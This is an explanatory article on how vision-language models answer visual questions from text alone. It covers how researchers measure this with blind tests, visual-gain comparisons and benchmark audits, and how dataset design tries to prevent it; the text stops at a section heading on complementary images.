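# Language shortcuts in visual question answering, and how question design and balancing try to prevent them

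## Visual question answering and how text alone can give the answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about a given image or video. For example, a system might receive a photograph of a street with the question "How many bikes are there?" and have to answer with a number. *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016) dates the first dataset for the task to 2014. Early work was intended for blind and partially sighted users, who could photograph something and ask about it. Newer systems also take video, and *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving and assistive robotics among the applications. Most systems today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and produce text.

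Researchers also use VQA to test visual understanding, but they noticed almost at once that a model can often get the right answer from the wording of the question, the answer options or the frequencies of answers in its training data. For example, it can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without an image. As Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, a high score therefore doesn't distinguish answers the model saw in the image from those it already knew from the text.

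### The task and its formats

A VQA model picks the answer *a* with the highest P(*a* | *q*, *I*), the probability of the answer given the question *q* and the image *I*. The best model in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) shows how early systems did this. One neural network turned the image into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for the question. The system multiplied the two lists element by element and used the product to compute a score for each possible answer. The possible answers were the 1,000 most frequent ones in the data, which covered about 83% of all answers. A present-day VLM generates its answer as text instead of choosing from a fixed list, but the task is the same.

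Tests differ in the form of the answer. In the open-ended format, the system must produce the answer itself, usually in one to three words. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and scored a system's answer as min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of people who gave that answer, so three matches earned full marks. Yes/no questions are a special case and made up 38% of the questions about photographs in their dataset.

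In the multiple-choice format, the system picks from a list of options, and the wrong options are called distractors. The dataset of Agrawal and colleagues offered 18 options per question. VideoMME, a widely used video test, has four, so random guessing yields 25%. Video questions also involve time. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2016) describes early examples in which a system had to fill gaps in captions about what came before or after a scene, or follow the plot of a film. In some newer tests, the system estimates a quantity, such as the size of a room, and gets partial credit for a close answer.

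### What counts as a language shortcut

A language shortcut is any pattern in the text or the answer data that lets a model answer a visual question without using the image or video. P(answer | question) is the probability that an answer is correct given only the question and any answer options, and P(answer | question, image) is the probability given the image as well. For "What color is this rose?", P("red" | question) might be 0.7, but with a clear photograph of a blue rose, P("blue" | question, image) is close to 1. A model that doesn't use the image does best by giving each question the answer with the highest P(answer | question), and it will usually be right when that probability is high.

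A hypothetical test has 100 open-ended questions. Fifty begin with "Is there a", and the answer to 35 of them is "yes". Thirty begin with "How many", and the answer to 12 of them is "2". Twenty begin with "What color", and the answer to five of them is "white". A program that always answers "yes" gets 35 questions right. A program that reads only the first two words of each question and gives the most common answer for that type gets 35 + 12 + 5 = 52 right. Its blind accuracy, meaning its accuracy when given the question and any answer options but no image, is 52%. If a model given the images scores 60%, the images may have contributed as little as eight percentage points.

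The program in this example exploits the answer prior, which is how often each answer is correct for a given kind of question, before anyone sees the image. Suppose a test has 100 questions of the form "Is there a clock ...?", 90 with the answer "yes", and 100 of the form "Is the man standing ...?", 90 with the answer "no". "Yes" and "no" are equally common over the whole test, yet a model that never sees the images can score 90%. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports similar skews in real data, where "yes" is correct for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" is correct for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". Balancing answers across the whole dataset therefore does little to prevent this shortcut. The answer has to be uncertain given the question, so that a model needs the image to find it.

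### What the first experiments found

Evidence that text alone can give the answer appeared with the first neural systems for the task. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained one version of their network on images and questions and another on questions alone, using DAQUAR, a dataset of 12,468 question-answer pairs about photographs of indoor scenes. On the full test set, the best version with images scored 19.43% and the best question-only version 17.15%. On a reduced set with fewer kinds of object, the scores were 34.68% and 32.32%. The reduced test had only 297 questions, so the version with images got about seven more right. When the network could give answers of several words, the question-only version scored higher on the reduced set, at 32.32% against 29.27%.

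Malinowski and colleagues then asked people to answer the DAQUAR questions without the images. The paper reports their score as 7.86% in the running text and 7.34% in the results table. The second figure is probably right, since the table also lists 7.86% as the score of an older system. By either figure, the question-only network scored more than nine points higher than people who couldn't see the images.

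The three researchers suggested that the network had picked up a form of common sense. That can be only part of the explanation, because the people had common sense too. The network, unlike the people, had trained on thousands of DAQUAR answers, from which it could learn what annotators tended to write about these rooms. It still led by 58% to 36% under the most lenient scoring in the study, which gives credit for words of related meaning. This suggests that people did not fall behind merely because they chose different words, such as "box" for "carton".

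The VQA dataset of Agrawal and colleagues appeared in the same year and was far larger, with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. The researchers told question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and to ask only questions that require the image. Even so, a network given only the question reached 50.39% accuracy in the open-ended format, compared with 57.75% for the best network that also used the images.

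| Test | Network, question only | Network, question and image | People, question only | People, question and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQUAR, full set | 17.15% | 19.43% | 7.34% | 50.20% |
| DAQUAR, reduced set | 32.32% | 34.68% | – | – |
| VQA, open-ended | 50.39% | 57.75% | 40.81% | 83.30% |
| VQA, multiple choice | 55.88% | 62.70% | – | – |

The image added about two points of accuracy each on yes/no questions and counting questions. Nearly all the benefit came from the remaining questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. A network given the image but no question scored 28.13%, slightly worse than answering "yes" to every question (29.66%).

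The scoring rule also helped programs that guessed. An answer earned full marks if three of the ten people asked had given it, so on some questions both "yes" and "no" counted as correct. As a result, a program that always answered "yes" scored about 71% on the dataset's yes/no questions, even though only 59% of the human answers to them were "yes".

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) noted in *Yin and Yang* that a network that ignored the image could correctly answer almost half of the questions in the VQA dataset, and that such scores could give a false impression of progress in computer vision.

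### Where the shortcuts come from

The simplest source of language shortcuts is skewed answer frequencies. Goyal and colleagues report that in the VQA dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that start with "How many". Some of this skew comes from which photographs people take and upload, and some from the world itself. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* that red, white, blue and black are the most common colors in daily life, so they are also the most common answers to "what color" questions.

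A second pattern arises when people write questions while looking at the image, because they tend to ask about what is there. For example, they ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" almost only about pictures that contain one. This effect is called visual priming bias. In the most extreme case, a program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, reached 87% accuracy on those questions. Collecting questions differently can weaken the bias. The questioners for *Visual Dialog* (2016), a dataset of conversations about images, could not see the picture and had to ask questions to form an idea of it, so they could not presuppose its contents to the same degree.

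Many newer datasets generate questions from templates, such as "How many [objects] are in this room?", instead of having people write them. A program fills in the blanks from a list of the objects in each scene. Templates remove the quirks of individual writers, but they repeat any regularity in the scenes or the program thousands of times in identical words.

The wording of a template alone can also give away the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests of whether a model recognizes that a question has no valid answer. In two parts of the MM-UPD benchmark, a simple classifier given only the question text separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 100% and 99.77%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The benchmark's makers had produced the unanswerable questions by deleting options or inserting stock phrases, and both left traces in the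 text.

In multiple-choice questions, the options can also give away the answer. A model can choose by style if the correct option is longer or more specific than the distractors, or by elimination if the distractors are absurd. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues give the example "In which direction is the person pouring the cooking oil?", where the alternatives to "into the wok" were the sink, the floor and the counter. In another of their examples, about how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, the option "It becomes more colorful" follows from the word "decorated".

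The last source is knowledge from outside the dataset. Current VLMs are built on large language models trained on a great deal of text, and many visual questions can be answered from general knowledge. For example, a model can answer that a person climbing down a cliff in a video relies on a rope without seeing the video, because most people doing so use one. In *MMGist* (2026), Yuan, Ruan and colleagues gave five fairly small commercial and open models the questions from 18 popular benchmarks without the images. The models answered 66.7% of questions correctly on AI2D, which covers school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions with figures.

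How often text alone gives the answer varies widely between tests. Singla and colleagues took 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks and ran six small open models on them. The models answered 40 to 69% of the questions correctly with the images and 5 to 9% without them. These models were smaller than the leading ones and received only the question text, so the difference from MMMU can't be attributed to any one cause. The experiment does show that blind scores can be low on ordinary visual questions.

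### Knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide these patterns into two types. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what a language model learned in pretraining, its first and largest stage of training on general text. Their example is the question "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual height of refrigerators. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the questions and answers of one benchmark, which a model can learn from examples but not from general text.

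Their statistical examples come from two template-based tests of spatial understanding. In VSI-Bench, which uses videos of indoor scenes, over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model that has learned to answer "books" and avoid "bookcase" will appear to judge depth even if it can't.

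The two classes behave differently as models improve. Brown and colleagues compared versions of one vision-language model built on language models of three sizes. On MMMU, the blind score (the score without images) rose with the size of the language model, and using the larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat. This fits the distinction, since a larger model has learned more about the world, but that doesn't help it predict that an answer in VSI-Bench will be "2". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU correctly without the images.

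A knowledge-based shortcut can therefore appear in a test that has not changed. VideoMME's designers had removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues nevertheless found that, given only the questions and options, GPT-4o scored 47.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.3% and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%, where chance is 25%.

Some cases belong to both classes. Bananas are yellow in the world, and "yellow" is also a common answer to questions about their color in the VQA dataset, so a correct "yellow" does not show which of the two the model used. The division is most useful to a test designer deciding how to fix a shortcut. The designer can correct skewed answer counts by changing the mix of answers in the dataset, but a question about the height of refrigerators has to be paired with an image of an unusual refrigerator or replaced.

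### Why training rewards the shortcut

Training adjusts a model to give the correct answers in the training data a higher probability, regardless of how the model arrives at them. On "How many" questions, the quickest early improvement is to link those two words with "2", which is the correct answer to more than a third of such questions. Counting the objects would give more correct answers, but it requires the model to find each object, tell it apart from its neighbors and keep a tally. Goyal and colleagues describe the structure of the world and of language as a simpler signal to learn from than images. Once the model has learned the simpler signal, only the questions where that signal leads to a wrong answer still train the model to use the image.

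The mistakes of trained models show signs of this shortcut. Guo and colleagues examined the wrong answers that several VQA models gave to "how many" questions. A large share were "2", "1" and "3", the most frequent correct answers in the training data. Errors from miscounting or a mix of other causes would probably have been spread over many numbers. Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to the combination of a biased dataset and a model too weak at using the image.

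Newer models show the same pattern. Brown and colleagues further trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions that they had generated from the templates of VSI-Bench but with different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score without video rose by 18.8 points, nearly as much as the 20.4-point rise with video that would normally be taken as a gain in spatial understanding. The model had never seen the test questions, but its training questions shared their regularities because both sets came from the same templates applied to similar rooms.

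Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of a common set of 263,000 image and video training questions from the text alone. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so some of those answers must be lucky guesses, and the share that can be worked out from the text is smaller. When a question can be answered from the text alone, a model in training receives the same reward whether or not it used the image or video.

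Ordinary testing does not expose the failure, because questions are usually collected in one pool and split at random into training and test sets, which gives both sets the same priors. In the VQA dataset, for example, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions in both sets. A model that has memorized the priors performs acceptably, and nobody can tell from the score whether an improvement came from better vision or better memorization. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. When they rearranged the data so that the priors differed between training and test, every model they tried lost accuracy.

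A blind test reveals more because it removes the image and measures how well a model still scores. Even in late 2026, the shortcuts it finds can be crude. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that many of the scores that held up without images came from models repeating a single answer that happened to match a frequent label.

### When a prior is reasonable

Language priors can also be useful. According to Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, a question indicates both what to look for in the image and what sort of answer would make sense. For example, a model needs to know that "What color is the plate?" calls for the name of a color, and it can learn this from text. *Learning content and context with language bias for Visual Question Answering* (2020) therefore argues that training should keep the part of language bias that supplies such context. The model takes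 a shortcut when it goes further and answers "white" because most plates are white.

Even a preference for "white" can be rational if the image leaves room for doubt. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine the two:

P(answer | question, image) ∝ P(image | answer, question) × P(answer | question)

Suppose photographs show nine yellow bananas for every green one, and a banana's appearance in one dim photograph is twenty times as likely if it is green as if it is yellow. The image changes the odds from 9 to 1 for yellow to 20 to 9 for green, so the probability of green is about 69%. The prior makes green less certain than the image alone would, but green is still the more likely answer. A model that takes the shortcut ignores the image evidence and answers "yellow", however clear the photograph.

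A test that a model can pass without using the image fails as a measure of vision. Questions with unexpected answers matter most for measuring it. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, accept that roses are mostly red and that a model should encounter this tendency in training. They propose scoring rare answers, such as "blue" for the color of a rose, separately from frequent ones, because a model that guesses the common answer will get the rare ones wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

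Whether a prior holds outside the dataset depends on where it comes from. Roses tend to be red outside the dataset too, so a model that relies on this will be right more often than not. But 98% of the answers to "Is there a clock" are "yes" because the people who wrote the questions were looking at clocks. A blind user who asks the same question about the street in front of her hasn't seen a clock, so the learned "yes" has no basis in her case.

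## Measuring how much a model answers without looking

The basic measurement is the blind test, which yields a model's blind accuracy. Two subtractions make that number easier to interpret:

blind gap = blind accuracy − chance accuracy

visual gain = accuracy with the image or video − blind accuracy

Chance accuracy is the expected score from random guessing, such as 20% on questions with five options. A large blind gap means the model can answer many questions from the text alone. A large visual gain means the model answers many more questions correctly when it has the image or video.

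For example, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026, on 500 questions from EgoSchema. Each question has five options and is about a three-minute video from a wearable camera. With only the questions and options, the model scored 47.6%, a blind gap of 27.6 points over the 20% expected from random guessing. With the videos it scored 80.6%, a visual gain of 33 points. The text alone was enough for nearly half of the model's 60.6-point lead over random guessing.

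| Test | Chance | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with video | Blind gap | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 27.6 | 33.0 |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 20.3 | 46.4 |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 15.4 | 43.7 |
| VideoMME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 13.9 | 41.5 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 12.1 | 25.3 |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 6.2 | 44.8 |

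With the videos, the model scored about the same on EgoSchema and Perception Test, but the text alone helps it far more on EgoSchema. Subtracting chance accuracy matters when comparing benchmarks. QBench-Video has the highest blind accuracy of the six in the table, but its questions have only two to four options, so random guessing already scores 37.3%.

Some of the blind gap doesn't require a language model. A program that applied simple rules to the wording of the questions and options beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. Gemini's blind accuracy was higher than the program's on every test, by 10.8 points on average.

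### Other ways to take away the input

Researchers can leave the image out, replace it with a black one or swap it for an unrelated one. When Piercy and colleagues replaced each video with a black one of the same length, Gemini's scores were within about four points of its scores with no video.

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, object that a blank image is unlike the images a model normally receives, so the model's response may be unpredictable. They instead pair each question with a random image from elsewhere in the same test. In one of their examples, a model given a diagram of a brain still correctly answered how many layers the Earth has. However, an unrelated image can suggest a wrong answer and push the score below what the model could get from the text alone.

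The same researchers also swapped the question while keeping the image and options. In one example, a model shown two creatures chose "symbiotic" from a list of relationships when the question was changed to ask where a giraffe was. They ran both swaps on 23 benchmarks, using the majority answer of three open models. Only four benchmarks consistently required both the image and the question. On many benchmarks designed to rule out text-only answers, the models could do well from the image and options without the question. A high visual gain therefore doesn't prove that a model connected the image to the question.

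Test designers can run this check before publication. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran it on PoVisLE, a Polish test. They gave 11 models the image and answer options without the question, then reviewed any question that the models got right more than about 60% of the time.

A stricter test withholds both the video and the question, leaving only the answer options. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried two such strategies on 115 video benchmarks. In one, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, chose from the options alone. The other always picked the position where the correct answer appeared most often. The better of the two beat chance by a statistically significant margin on 78 benchmarks, with a margin of up to 63 points.

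Piercy and colleagues also hid the options, leaving only the video and an instruction to reply with a letter. Gemini then scored close to chance on all six tests, so its blind gaps can't be explained by certain letters being correct more often than others.

In an ordinary blind test, the answer the text suggests is usually correct. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026) designed tests where that answer is wrong. They rearranged cooking videos so that, for example, someone served the food before cooking it, and asked which action came first or last. In other tests, they supplied a black video, and the correct response was to say that there was nothing to see.

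| | Rearranged video | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% |

Across their errors, the six models in this part of the study chose the answer that sounded most plausible from the text 56 to 70% of the time. The two columns measure different things, since a model that invents an answer without a video may still use the video when it has one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, nearly always answered as if the black video had shown something, but usually followed the rearranged video.

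### Equal scores with different visual gains

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses the video or relies mostly on the text. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) measured the visual gain, which Lee calls the Visual Dependency Gap, of 20 models on 600 questions from VideoMME, with a black screen as the blind condition. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-2B, had almost the same accuracy with the videos, at 51.4% and 51.3%. On black screens they scored 40.7% and 29.5%. Their visual gains were 10.7 and 21.8 points, so the videos added about twice as much to the smaller model's score.

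Part of this difference arises because a model that already answers many questions from the text has fewer left to gain. Qwen3-VL-8B got 59.3% of the questions wrong on black screens, and its gain of 10.7 points is 18% of that. InternVL2-2B got 70.5% wrong, and its gain of 21.8 points is 31% of that. The relative gap between the models narrows but doesn't disappear. An improved language model can therefore lower the visual gain from one generation of a model to the next, even if the newer model's vision is no worse.

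Among the other models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 55.2% with the videos and 23.7% without them, which is about chance for four options. Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% with the videos and 41.5% without them. InternVL2.5-78B scored 45.2% in both conditions, although Lee ran a compressed version, and the compression may have impaired its visual processing.

The visual gain is also a net figure. In Lee's breakdown of VideoMME, about 31% of questions were answered correctly only with the video, and 6 to 7% only without it. Another 30% were answered correctly either way, and 32% wrongly either way. The video therefore changed the outcome on about 37 to 38% of questions, for a net gain of about 24 points.

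A question-by-question comparison can show where one model's lead comes from. On 86 of 462 questions from MVBench, a test with shorter videos, only one of InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly, and on 58 of those it was InternVL2-8B. A lead that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0003). With black screens in place of the videos, Lee found no reliable difference between the two models (p = 0.53), so InternVL2-8B's lead probably came from making more use of the videos, which the accuracy scores alone couldn't have established.

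Song and colleagues also report blind results for some of the strongest models of late 2026. They tested the models on 840 difficult video questions and let them use tools to crop and search the videos.

| | With video | Blind | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | 18.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.5% | 20.7% | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 24.9% | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 23.9% | 30.8 |
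| People | 55.0% | 17.5% | 37.5 |

These models clearly use the videos, but their low blind scores are weak evidence about other tests, because Song and colleagues had chosen questions that weaker models failed to answer by shortcuts. Because of this selection, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they used to screen the questions, scored only 1.4% blind, far worse than random guessing.

### Training a text-only model on the test itself

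A blind test measures what a model can already answer from the text. It doesn't measure what a model could learn from the test's own regularities, such as books nearly always being the closer of two objects in CV-Bench. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to find these. It works as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
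3. Score the model on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat the process so that each fold serves once as the fifth, and average the scores over all questions.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

The model was Qwen2-7B. On multiple-choice questions, its score is the probability it assigns to the correct option. On numerical questions, it gets partial credit for close answers. The last step removes the effect of Qwen2-7B's existing world knowledge, leaving the effect of what it learned from the other questions in the test.

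| Test | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the scores in the table. The GPT-4o column is based on the number of correct answers rather than average probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the other columns.

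A low blind score that rises sharply after training on some of the test's questions, as on VSI-Bench, points to statistical shortcuts. General knowledge helps little there, but the model can use patterns in some questions to answer others. A blind score that starts high and barely rises points to knowledge-based shortcuts, as when Qwen2-7B was trained on some MMMU questions and tested on the rest.

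If a model scores low without images before training and gains little from training, neither method has found much evidence of shortcuts. Brown and colleagues included MMStar as a control for this case, because its designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 before training, close to its 24.2 on MMStar. The two benchmarks would have looked about equally safe in an ordinary blind test. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

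If both numbers are high, a test has both kinds of shortcut. CV-Bench's weakness is mainly statistical. The gain on it is 13.1 points, but GPT-4o's score of 44.8% is only 3 points above the 41.8% expected from random guessing.

Training added 5.4 points even on MMStar, the control, so the 4.1-point gain on VideoMME is weak evidence of a learnable pattern. MMMU's result depends on the scoring rule. If the model gets one point for each correct answer, its gain is +5.4 instead of −0.7, about the same as on MMStar.

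Random folds can exaggerate the gain, because questions about the same room may fall into both the training folds and the test fold. Keeping each scene within a single fold lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of it came from patterns that hold across scenes. The CV-Bench gain was less stable, ranging from about 13 to 18 points between runs.

Brown and colleagues also built a version that is faster and easier to interpret, using hand-made text features instead of a language model. On questions about an object's size, for example, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that type of object. Dishwashers barely vary in size, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without seeing it. Both versions score each question individually, which helps designers decide which questions to rewrite or remove.

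The Test-set Stress-Test measures the test rather than the models evaluated on it, since those models normally don't have access to the correct answers. But the experiment with LLaVA-Video-7B showed that a model can learn the same regularities from training questions that share the test's templates.

### When one frame is enough

Even a video test with a small blind gap may not require the whole video. A model might answer from one frame, or from several frames without using their order. Lee therefore added two steps between the black screen and the original video. The model received a single frame repeated for the length of the video in one step, and all the frames in random order in the other.

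| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled frames | Original video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 29.5% | 38.0% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% |

For LLaVA-Video-7B, a single frame added 9.2 points, seeing different frames added another 18.5, and putting them in order added only one. Among the 16 models in this experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-72B benefited most from order, gaining 7.8 points. Qwen3-VL-8B had such a small visual gain because it got almost as much from one frame as from the whole video.

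These results could mean that the questions don't depend on frame order or that the models can't use it, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. More frames per second did not consistently help on the questions that VideoMME labels as temporal reasoning. *Lost in Time* (2024) had earlier found the same weakness on MVBench, where shuffling the frames changed scores by an average of only 2.3 points.

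*TempCore* (2025) found that choosing the right frames made a clear difference on 5.6% of MVBench questions and 29.7% of VideoMME questions. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes sorting questions into three groups: those a language model can answer alone, those that depend on what is visible but not on its order, and those that depend on order. A separate score for each group is more informative than one average.

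If researchers remove the video but keep the subtitles, a model may still find the answer in the dialogue. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, extended visual gain to such cases with a modality importance score. For video, the score is how much accuracy increases when the inputs include the video, with or without subtitles, compared with subtitles alone. They calculated the score for each question and found few that required a model to combine video and subtitles.

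### Audits of video benchmarks

Two audits in 2026 applied many of these tests at once. *Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim et al., 2026) examined 14 video benchmarks with six tests. In five, the models received only the question and options, or a transcript of the sound, captions, the middle frame or shuffled frames. The sixth used a simple image-matching model that does not model time. With only the question and options, three open models scored 34 to 36%, compared with about 26% for random guessing. With shuffled frames, the scores were 51 to 52%.

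Lim and colleagues counted a question as solvable by a shortcut if all three models in any one of the tests answered it correctly. By this rule, 54% of the questions were solvable without visual input or without temporal context. The share that models could answer blind is lower than 54%. The blind test flagged 2,751 questions, while the test with shuffled frames, which still show everything in the video except its order, flagged 8,280.

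Requiring all three models to answer correctly limits the effect of lucky guesses. If one correct answer is enough, the share rises to 92.7%, but guessing alone could produce a figure that high. Six tests with three models each give 18 attempts per question. If every model guessed independently with a 26% chance of success, at least one attempt would succeed on more than 99% of questions. All three models would succeed together in at least one test on only about 10%. Even the strict rule flags too many questions. When people checked 1,758 questions that only the shuffling test had flagged, they found that 804 did depend on the order of events.

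Song and colleagues audited 115 benchmarks with a series of attacks, each given more information than the last. They considered a benchmark broken if an attack's margin over chance came within five points of the margin Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved with 32 frames of the video. Seventeen benchmarks broke when the attacker had only the answer options, and 13 more broke when it also had the questions. Another five broke when the attacker could use the answers to other questions in the same benchmark, a weakness like the one the Test-set Stress-Test detects. In total, 35 benchmarks broke before the attacker had seen any frames, and 38 withstood every attack.

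Of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 34% failed as visual tests when models received no visual input, compared with 19% of the older ones. Song and colleagues suggest this may be because language models now help write many of the questions and answers, which can let a model work out the answer from the text alone.

A broken benchmark doesn't always have a large blind gap. If the questions are so hard that Gemini scores near chance even with the video, an attack with very little information can come within five points of Gemini's score. Several of the benchmarks that broke when the attacker saw only the answer options were this hard. The attacker could also be a different model from the reference, such as Claude Opus 5, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much any one model gains from seeing the video.

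### Hiding the part of the image that matters

Removing the whole image shows whether a model needs some visual input, but not whether it used the relevant part. A more precise test hides only that part. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurs the region a question is about and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. If a question asks about the color of a car and the probabilities barely move when the car is blurred, the model probably didn't base its answer on the car. Across six models and four benchmarks, the study found that insensitivity depended more on the question and image than on the model.

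*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurs the whole image in seven increasing steps and counts the answers that never change. Using seven steps reduces the role of luck, because a model guessing at random on a yes/no question would repeat its original answer half the time after one blur, but only once in 128 times across all seven. An unchanged answer can still be justified if the blurred image shows enough to answer the question, as when a blue sky stays blue under heavy blur.

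Hiding part of an image can also change a model's answer just because the image now looks strange. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) controls for this with a second mask of the same size in a random place. A change in the answer is evidence of visual grounding only if hiding the relevant object has a larger effect than hiding a random area. As the title indicates, a model may depend on the image even when the question can't be answered from the image.

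### What blind tests can miss

A blind score near chance doesn't prove that a test requires vision. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why with SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence. A with B meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts", and A with D meant "neither". Other pairs reused these letters so that no single code word gave away the answer. A model given only one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model given both could answer perfectly from the code words alone.

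The same could happen with images. Suppose that in one test, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "yes" when the photograph has a date stamp and "no" when it doesn't, and the reverse is true for "Is there a cat?" If both answers are equally common for each question, blind accuracy is 50%. A model that reads the question and checks the photograph only for a date stamp would score 100%, a visual gain of 50 points, without recognizing any animals.

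Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which usually doesn't help a person, raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved about 15% of the examples that researchers would otherwise have classed as hard. Tests that hide the relevant region offer some protection against such shortcuts, because a model that relies on a date stamp will give the same answer when the dog is hidden.

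Blind scores also depend on the model and how researchers score its answers. A weak language model may fail to use a shortcut that a stronger one can exploit. Models sometimes refuse to answer without an image, and Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong, so its blind scores may understate what it could infer from the text. Telling the model in the prompt that the image is missing can also affect its score.

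The format of a model's answers can distort its blind score. On QBench-Video, the official scoring program gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a blind score of 17.3%, less than half the score expected from random guessing. Piercy and colleagues found that 562 of its 868 answers were letters in parentheses, which the program didn't accept. They rescored the same answers with a more flexible program and got 50.8%. A blind score far below chance is often a sign of this kind of error.

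A high blind score is also ambiguous, because a model may have inferred the answers from general knowledge or clues in the options, or it may have seen the test questions in its training data. Piercy and colleagues point out that removing the video can't distinguish between these explanations, and the companies that build the leading models don't publish all their training data.

A high blind score does not prove that a model takes the shortcut when it has the image. Asked the color of a banana, a model may answer "yellow" from the text alone when there is no image, but use the image when there is one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses the same problem in text tasks and recommends changing the input that the model might be ignoring. If the image is changed to show a green banana and the model still answers "yellow", it has relied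 on the text.

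## Asking the same question about images with different answers

Complementary images are two similar images for which the same question has different correct answers. For example, a photograph of a yellow banana and one of a green banana could be complementary images for the question "What color is the banana?" A model that uses only the text gets the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and is wrong at least once. Building a dataset with complementary images makes many language shortcuts useless from the start, while a blind test can find shortcuts after the dataset is finished.

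### Yes/no questions about drawn scenes

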